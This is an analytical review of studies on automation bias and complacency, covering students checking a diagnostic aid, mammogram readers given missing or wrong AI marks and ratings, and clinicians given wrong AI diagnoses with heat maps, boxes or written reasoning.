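The evidence that people look at information without taking it in is less direct than the evidence that they check incompletely. A click shows that a reading was on the screen, not that the student looked at it. The recall test can also be interpreted in more than one way, and only four students misreported what they had seen, which is too few to settle which interpretation is right. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much too low. They may have paid too little attention to the reading and filled in the gap afterwards, much as some pilots "remembered" signs of a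 fire that had never appeared. But the aid's diagnosis may also have led them to misread the number as they looked at it. Manzey and colleagues consider this misreading unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

People rarely discounted what they saw in the scenarios or the Berlin recall test, but the evidence in both was unusually clear. The scenarios gave exact reliabilities, and the spacecraft readings contradicted the false diagnosis. People can discount evidence more easily when it is open to interpretation. The airline pilots who examined a better route but still chose the computer's path between two storms came closer to discounting than to either kind of inattention.

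### A model based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey propose a model to explain both complacency and automation bias. In their model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation together affect how much attention the person gives to checking. For example, an aid that is nearly always right seems to need little checking. A person who pays less attention consults less evidence, or consults it without properly taking it in.

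Checking less saves effort and does no harm as long as the aid is right. Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit could strengthen itself, as correct advice raises trust, greater trust leads to less checking, and the lack of bad consequences rewards the person for checking less. Checking less leads to an error only when the aid gives wrong advice or fails to flag a problem. If the person notices the failure, trust falls and checking increases, and the researchers expected one failure to have a stronger effect than one success.

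The model therefore predicts that people who have seen an aid fail will make fewer errors, and that people who have had a long run of correct advice will make more. It also suggests that people will cut back first on the checks that take the most effort. The experiment with 88 students tested the effects of failure and success together. Half the students saw a false diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some then received five correct diagnoses before the final false one, and others received 20.

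Seeing the aid fail early did seem to help. Only two of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. By Fisher's test, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if early failure made no difference, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while it was working, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything, so asking such people how much they trust an aid would be a poor way to judge how carefully they check it.

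Contrary to the prediction, students were no more likely to follow a false diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. Six of the 44 did so after five correct diagnoses, and five did so after 20. Nor did students open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the experiment with three aids, they gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful, but this could be a sensible way to save effort. Manzey and colleagues point out that such changes usually take months or years at work, whereas a laboratory session lasts only a couple of hours. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people gradually become careless, and it provides no evidence that they do.

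Students completed slightly fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. In a comparison of three aids, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required two, and 93.1% when it required three or four. Some diagnoses also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened, and they completed 91.1% of those checks. Most of the decline on these hardest checks came from students whose aid carried out repairs for them. They usually opened the readings but left out the adjustments.

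Skitka argued that omission errors, which follow missing advice, and commission errors, which follow wrong advice, have a single cause, a lack of vigilance. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish between the two. They examined the first failure after a period in which a decision aid had worked correctly, and they link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

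When an aid gives a diagnosis, the person has a prompt to check and a specific claim to test, but when it gives no message, the person has to keep watching the system without either.

Bahner and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of division. During training, half of their students used an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults, while the other half were only told that the aid could fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. By the second missed fault the groups were about equal, presumably because everyone had now experienced one. Yet the students who had experienced missed faults in training were no better at catching the false diagnosis at the end.

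The students seem to have learned not to rely on the aid to announce every fault, while continuing to trust its diagnoses. Those who overlooked an unannounced fault were also no more likely than the others to follow the false diagnosis. Vigilance in one task may therefore be a poor guide to vigilance in the other, although an experiment with 23 people could easily have missed a moderate link. This doesn't refute the attention model, since a person can pay close attention to one function of an aid and little to another.

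## Mammogram readers given wrong marks and wrong ratings

Breast screening lets researchers study how professionals respond to both missing and wrong advice, because software can assist these professionals in two ways. Computer-aided detection marks places that might be cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and the person reading the mammogram decides what they are. Other programs rate how suspicious the mammogram is, which amounts to suggesting a conclusion.

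Missing a cancer because the software did not mark it is an omission error, and accepting a wrong rating is a commission error. A mark on healthy tissue is easy to check because the reader knows where to look, but it may draw attention away from other areas or make the tissue seem more suspicious than it is.

### Cancers that the software missed

In an earlier British trial, 50 mammogram readers judged the same 180 cases with and without marks from detection software, and the marks made no difference on average. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how people respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those, leaving nine unmarked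 and marking only places without cancer on the other 11.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined the films along with a printout of the marks. They were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the printout. They then decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. The researchers did not tell them that the software would miss many more cancers than before, and chose cases that would hide the change.

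The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. Because this was so low, the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard and asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without marks. Those readers recalled 68%.

| Share of women recalled | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
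| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 12 healthy women, marks on the films | 8% | 13% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks on the films | 6% | 12% |

Much of the difficulty came from the films themselves. Readers who saw no marks found 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, but only 46% of those it had left unmarked, a gap of 44 percentage points. Among readers who saw the marks, the gap was 60 points, so the software can't explain most of it.

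The remaining difference may not all be due to the marks either. The researchers decided to add the second group only after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers at random. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers in the group with marks and six of the 19 in the other, so the group with marks was not obviously less qualified. But it also recalled nine points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which a missing mark cannot explain. This difference could be chance. If instead these readers were generally more reluctant to recall women, the marks would account for about four points of the loss for cancers where the marks were elsewhere, and about 16 points where there were no marks.

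On the 27 unmarked cases, the percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.07 and a criterion of 0.64 for readers without marks, and a d′ of about 0.75 and a criterion of 1.18 for readers with the blank printouts. With cancer as the signal and recall as a "yes", a higher criterion means more reluctance to recall. If only their willingness to recall had changed, the readers with printouts would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers instead of 21%. So reluctance explains a little over half of the drop from 46% to 21%. This is a rough estimate because there were only nine cancers and the rates are averaged over many readers.

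The readers had some reason for their reluctance. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so a blank printout meant roughly a 15% chance of cancer. In the new set, the chance was one in three. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that using a blank printout as reassurance could be rational with software that marks so many healthy places. But the readers mistakenly kept doing so after the software's performance had changed, and some apparently never noticed the change. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

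Six experienced readers later re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Of the other 24 cancers, readers with marks found 61% and readers without marks found 73%, a smaller gap than for all 30.

### Whether the readers searched less or judged differently

A reader with a blank printout may stop searching too soon, or may find something ambiguous and dismiss it because it is unmarked. Recall decisions don't show which happened, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the paper forms from the original trial, on which readers had noted each place that caught their attention and how suspicious it was. They analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. Because the same people had read the films with and without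 marks, differences between groups of readers could not distort the comparison.

| Change when readers could see the marks, in percentage points | Noted the area at all | Rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous area, correctly marked | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancerous area, unmarked or wrongly marked | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Healthy area, falsely marked | +12.3 | +4.9 |

These effects are much smaller than the 25-point difference between the two groups on unmarked cancers. They were measured on single areas instead of whole cases, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but these effects come from a sounder comparison. They are good evidence that missing marks do some harm, and they give reason to doubt that the harm is usually as great as the earlier experiment implied.

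The trial found no average effect because the harm from missing marks roughly offset the benefit from correct ones. A missing mark hurt readers' performance nearly twice as much as a correct mark helped it, so the software would have had to mark about 65% of the cancerous areas correctly for the two effects to cancel out. It marked 48 of 82, or 59%.

When the software falsely marked healthy areas, readers noted many more of them, but the increase in areas they called suspicious was less than half as large. Readers seem to have looked at many of the false marks and dismissed them, as the designers intended. But they were still more likely to call healthy tissue suspicious when it was marked. Alberdi and colleagues conclude that readers used the marks partly as a guide to diagnosis, although the manufacturer meant them only as a guide to where to look.

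The forms also showed that more than one in eight decisions to recall a woman with cancer were based on some other part of the image, and this was equally common with and without marks. Counting recalls treats such a decision as a cancer found, although the reader had not identified the cancer. Such decisions may also explain why, in the 2004 experiment, four unaided readers recalled one woman and six recalled another, when the experienced readers had thought almost nobody would find either cancer.

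Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening service, because a written form doesn't record where a reader looked. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without help, then again at least six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

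Readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these films, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), take this as a sign that readers searched less where the AI had not highlighted the cancer. They may be right, but the rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while the detection rate fell by almost half. An average over the whole film also can't show whether a reader's eyes ever reached the cancer. If they did, the reader may have noticed the cancer and dismissed it, or looked at it without recognising it, as some of the Berlin students seem to have done with their gauges.

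The study also found that, on 14 healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked, the share that readers correctly declined to recall rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This fits poorly with the idea that readers simply follow marks. With the AI, they recalled fewer women both where it had wrongly marked something and where it had missed a cancer. All of them did the unaided reading first, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall women the second time.

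Another possible explanation is that the AI showed a score beside each mark, from 10 to 100, for how suspicious the area was. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on this mammogram without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the display served as a rating as well as a guide to where to look.

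Directing attention to marked areas is also how such software helps. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 breast radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), they found cancer more accurately with the AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. Spending less time on the rest of the breast is worthwhile if the marks cover nearly all the cancers, but not in a test set where researchers have deliberately included many of the software's failures.

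Results from actual screening are more favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people. The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If readers using AI had been overlooking more cancers, one would expect more to be found between screenings, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AI-supported screening also cut reading work by 44%. These benefits outweighed any harm from missing marks in that programme, but the trial tested an entire screening procedure, so it does not isolate the effect of marks or measure how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

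### Weaker readers gained and stronger readers lost

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different people. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such effects in the same British trial of 50 readers. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled people at random would score zero, and a perfect reader would score one. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

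The researchers then fitted two statistical models, which estimated the probability that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d, with and without marks. The effect of the marks is the difference between them:

impact(d, s) = p_with(d, s) − p_without(d, s)

A map of these estimates showed gains for most readers on easier cancers and losses for the best readers on harder ones. The researchers used the map to divide the readers and cancers into groups, then checked the original decisions. For the 44 weaker readers, marks raised the detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, marks lowered the rate on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

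With marks, each weaker reader found, on average, less than one extra cancer among the 45 easier ones, while each of the strongest readers missed about two more among the 15 harder ones. Without marks, the strongest readers found about 40% of the harder cancers and the others about 29%. With marks, the strongest found about 26%, so they lost their advantage.

This result is less certain than the margins of error suggest, because the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects were, and because six readers is a very small sample.

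Another problem is that the researchers identified the strongest readers by their performance without marks. Because a top score on any test is partly due to luck, these readers would tend to do a little worse on a second reading even if the marks had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this influenced their results much, because ability and the share of cancers found without marks were not significantly correlated. But the correlation was not far from significant, and a study of 50 readers could easily miss a moderate correlation.

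The 2008 analysis of the forms avoided this problem by averaging each reader's ability over both readings. It still estimated that the marks hindered the most able 10% to 20% of readers on areas of moderate difficulty. But these areas were cancerous and the software had marked them correctly, so wrong or missing marks did not mislead the readers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who see many false marks may come to treat a mark on a doubtful area as a reason to be less suspicious. If so, these experts were discounting good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The finding is therefore weak evidence that strong readers rely on the marks too much.

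A firmer result from the 2013 analysis is that the software did worst where readers most needed help. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. The same could well be true of image classifiers. If a classifier tends to mislabel the pictures that people also find confusing, people will catch fewer of its errors than their accuracy on ordinary pictures would suggest.

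### Wrong ratings from a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect of ratings. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying findings in breast images. Doctors use the category to decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

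| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated between two and three on average, and the most experienced correctly rated between five and six. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the most experienced group had read mammograms for nearly 11 years on average, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

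Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have rated 28 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, or 70%. If the rates in the table held across those 40, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Only the very experienced did as well as they would have by accepting every suggestion. The result resembles that of the students in the flight simulator, who did almost exactly as well as if they had followed every directive.

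The 60-point drop is the gap between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI, so the harm from wrong suggestions can't be separated from the benefit of right ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If their unaided accuracy would have been lower, more of the gap was benefit and less was harm.

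The experiment with marks showed that comparing right and wrong output can be misleading when the software fails on the hardest cases. Simulating the AI reduces this danger because the experimenters could put wrong suggestions on any images they liked, but these mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. Three wrong suggestions in ten is also far more than radiologists would meet in practice, as Sánchez points out, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The study is strong evidence that radiologists can be swayed, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens in a clinic.

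It is harder to say whether the radiologists were neglecting to check. Their reading times fell during the experiment, which could mean that they checked less or that they got used to the display. The inexperienced radiologists, who had read mammograms for an average of five months, gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings a median of two. Someone with those beliefs might examine an image carefully, reach a different answer and still accept the AI's. That would be discounting, which is easier to do with a mammogram than with the clear readings in the Berlin experiments.

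Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that put the mammogram in too high a category. Following such advice tends to lead to unnecessary tests, while following advice that is too low can leave a cancer undetected. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. In the terms used for the flight experiments, both are commission errors, because the radiologist follows wrong advice from the machine.

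The display could also show a heat map, as the image captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explain, and the radiologists could turn it off. No group worked with the suggestions alone, so the map's effect is unknown. Even with the map available, the radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reported a smaller gap in a simulation with radiology residents, doctors still in training. The residents saw cancer risk estimates written by a language model, some deliberately wrong. They chose the correct BI-RADS category in 72.7% of assessments when the estimate was right and 62.0% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for decisions about the patient's care,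 which were correct in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong.

Residents in this study had to turn an estimate of risk into a category, while the radiologists in the earlier experiment could copy the suggestion. The wrong estimates may also have been smaller errors. For example, in one benign case, the model gave an intermediate risk instead of a low one. Either difference could explain the smaller effect, and the study did not separate them.

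Sánchez suggests that conclusions might be more dangerous than marks because a doctor can check a mark by looking at one place, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. It is plausible for marks that are present but does not cover missing marks, because checking a blank printout means searching the whole film. This difference in effort may explain why readers dismissed many false marks but often overlooked unmarked cancers.

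No experiment described here gave some readers wrong marks and others wrong ratings for the same mammograms, so the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly. Some commercial products would not allow such an experiment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, used a product that gave both marks and an overall verdict for each examination.

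An image label is a conclusion, so it is more like a rating than a mark. But most people can easily tell a teapot from a watering can, whereas assigning a BI-RADS category requires trained judgement. People checking labels on ordinary photographs should therefore catch more errors than these radiologists did, except when the correct label depends on specialist knowledge, as with bird species.

### Wrong advice in prescribing and diagnosis

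The effects of wrong advice are not limited to images. The prescribing software described earlier led to both omission and commission errors.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in 2026, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half the physicians, the experimenters put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered suggestions, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the course made physicians harder to mislead.

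Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice, since access to a more accurate machine does not guarantee that they will adopt its answers. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. The model scored 92% when the researchers used it alone. The physicians may have written poor questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure either.

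Wrong advice may do similar harm whether it comes from a machine or a person. In an experiment that Sánchez also cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent.

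## Doctors shown the machine's reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The experiment with wrong mammogram ratings could not show whether the heat map helped or hurt. To find out, researchers need to give two groups of doctors the same wrong advice and show only one group a rationale. A rationale is anything displayed to indicate why the machine gave its output, such as a heat map, a box around part of an X-ray or a written argument.

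A plausible heat map can make a mistake look reasonable, but one that covers an irrelevant part of the image may alert a doctor to a problem. Studies need to report results for wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases where the advice was correct, so the improvement it reported is not evidence that explanations help doctors catch errors.

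### Heat maps from a model that had learned to detect age

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI software to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a model is wrong if they can see what it relied on. Its participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states.

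In an online survey, each clinician read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input, the next six included an AI model's predictions, and one included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

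University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the team built one of the biases into a model. They trained it to predict a patient's age from the X-ray, then presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. The model therefore gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over, whatever the state of their lungs. Bones tend to lose density with age, so an X-ray contains clues to how old a patient is, and the heat maps showed the model using those clues. In one patient without pneumonia, the map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so this was a plain sign that the score was worthless, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

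| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have slightly worsened the harm caused by the model's wrong advice, or undone up to nearly two-thirds of it, but they almost certainly did not undo all of it.

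The comparison between the two models also suggests that clinicians weren't using the heat maps to spot bad predictions. Accuracy was higher with heat maps than without them, by 1.5 points when the model was sound and 2.3 points when it was biased. If clinicians had been using the maps to catch errors, the maps should have helped much more with the biased model, because only its maps had an obvious fault to find.

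These figures measure overall diagnostic accuracy, not the rate at which clinicians caught errors. But The Hospitalist reports that the loss with the biased model came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly rule out. Clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, as would be expected if they were following scores that were too high. If the maps had led them to reject many more of those scores, accuracy would have recovered. The study therefore found no detectable change in error catching.

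Jabbour and colleagues chose maps that they considered obviously wrong, and expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. It is unclear why this did not happen, because the researchers did not record what people looked at. Some clinicians may have ignored the map, and others may have seen the coloured bones without realising what they implied about the score, especially if they already thought heat maps were imprecise. Jabbour favours something like the second account, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

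The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were clinicians who make treatment decisions. The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might understand the explanations better.

### Neurosurgeons and three misread brain scans

Neurosurgeons regularly use brain scans to plan operations, so they might be better at judging a heat map of one. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, showed 35 neurosurgeons and neurosurgical trainees in Canada 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They had to decide whether each tumour was grade II or III, or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade.

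For each scan, the surgeon first gave an answer alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change the answer, and finally saw a heat map and could change it again. The researchers made the maps with SmoothGrad, which they chose from 16 methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully. Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

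The AI was right about 22 of the 25 scans. Jin and colleagues also published counts that make it possible to look at its correct and wrong predictions separately:

| AI prediction | Surgeon right alone | Right after seeing the prediction | Right after seeing the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

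Since there were only two possible answers, a surgeon who was right when the AI was wrong had rejected its prediction. The prediction alone led surgeons to abandon eight correct answers, and adding the heat map barely changed how often they caught the AI's errors. The counts imply that after seeing the map, surgeons rejected three wrong predictions they had previously accepted, but accepted two they had rejected.

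All 89 of those decisions concern the same three scans, so different mistakes by the AI might have produced a different result. The map also had little chance to change the surgeon's answer, because it appeared after the surgeon had already answered twice, and people are often reluctant to revise an answer they have just confirmed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing the results when the explanation comes before the prediction.

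The surgeons' comments suggest another reason. They found the maps useful for locating features and lesions that are easy to miss, but the maps didn't explain what the highlighted features were or why they indicated a particular grade. One surgeon wondered whether a highlight marked dead tissue in the centre of the tumour, but then saw dead tissue elsewhere that the map hadn't highlighted.

The surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among four examples that the researchers chose for illustration, the map for one correct prediction averaged 3.1, while the map for one supposedly wrong prediction averaged 6.7. Jin and colleagues question the official diagnosis in the second case, so the AI may have been right. If such mismatches are common, a surgeon who trusts only predictions with sensible-looking maps will often reject good advice.

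Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it. About two-thirds of the surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the AI. This would be a weakness if the maps were optional, because a surgeon who agrees with the AI has little reason to ask for an explanation, even if both are wrong and nobody else is checking. In 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong, the surgeon had already made the same mistake independently.

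### Boxes on an X-ray compared with a similar example

A program can explain a diagnosis by using a map or box to show which part of the image mattered, or by showing a typical example of the disease and stating that the patient's image resembles it. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists; the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

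Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis from a supposed AI assistant, which the researchers described as performing about as well as experts. Six suggestions were correct and two were wrong. For about half the physicians, boxes on the X-ray marked the regions that had supposedly informed the diagnosis. The others saw the X-ray next to an example from the AI's training data. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to resemble those of a very good system.

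| Physicians' diagnoses that were correct | With boxes | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI suggestion wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the suggestion was correct, doctors shown boxes did clearly better than those shown examples. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. A rough calculation that treats every diagnosis as independent puts the boxes group between 11 points worse and 6 points better than the examples group, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

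A physician can reject a wrong suggestion and still give another wrong diagnosis, so the share who caught the error may have been somewhat higher than these percentages. The experiment compared boxes with examples, but it had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation helps.

The physicians' accuracy depended more on which mistake the AI made than on the kind of explanation it gave. About half still diagnosed pneumonia correctly when the AI suggested congested lung veins, but only eight of 58 identified a broken rib when it suggested a lung nodule. The broken rib was the hardest diagnosis even with correct advice, so some of the 50 physicians who missed it would probably have done so without the misleading suggestion.

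Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI, which they call "simple trust". Physicians who saw boxes agreed faster than those who saw examples, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they considered the advice for about 20 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for those who saw examples. This suggests that boxes encourage people to accept advice without much checking, although a box can also save time legitimately by showing where to look. The physicians seemed unaware of this, since the type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

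### Written reasons from a language model

A box or heat map doesn't explain why the marked area matters, which was one of the neurosurgeons' main complaints. A language model can give the reasons in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 101 US radiologists and 20 published cases that each included a short description and a CT or MRI scan.

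The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis for each case. A control group worked alone, and three other groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. One gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues left all the model's mistakes in place.

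Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They did 12.2 percentage points better than the control group and 7.2 points better than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their separate figures for wrong diagnoses give only partial support for this:

| Format | Cases the model got right, of 20 | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
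|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 13 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 30.4% |

The ranges reflect whether the text that came with a wrong diagnosis was itself accurate.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw a plain diagnosis, who rejected between 69% and 75%. The reasoning looks helpful only in comparison with the list, whose readers rejected between 20% and 37%.

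Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because the model got one more case right when it reasoned this way. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted more of the correct diagnoses, particularly when the accompanying text contained mistakes (94.0%, compared with 81.2% for the plain format). Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, reasoning had no significant effect.

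Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may have done poorly because naming five options stopped doctors from thinking of a sixth. But the formats failed on different cases, so the list's mistakes may instead have been more convincing. The researchers also counted a radiologist as following the model whenever the two diagnoses matched, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone.

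### Correct advice with scrambled reasons

In all these experiments, the advice was wrong and the researchers varied the reasons given for it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead kept the machine's advice and replaced its reasons with nonsense. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten items that most influenced each recommendation, such as a recent blood glucose reading.

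Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients under three conditions. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 when they saw a recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation for it. The explanation's extra benefit was not statistically significant, but the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations, so that each item appeared with a randomly chosen effect on the dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but real situation. The clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

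The result suggests that doctors respond to the content of an explanation. Perhaps they can recognise a bad reason more easily when it names a blood glucose reading than when it is a patch of colour on a bone. But the study does not measure whether doctors catch errors, because the researchers altered the reasons and not the recommended doses. Their measure of benefit also combines accuracy with confidence, and a clinician who loses confidence after seeing absurd reasons may be reacting sensibly, even if the dose is right. The finding is tentative because the study had only eight clinicians and ten cases.

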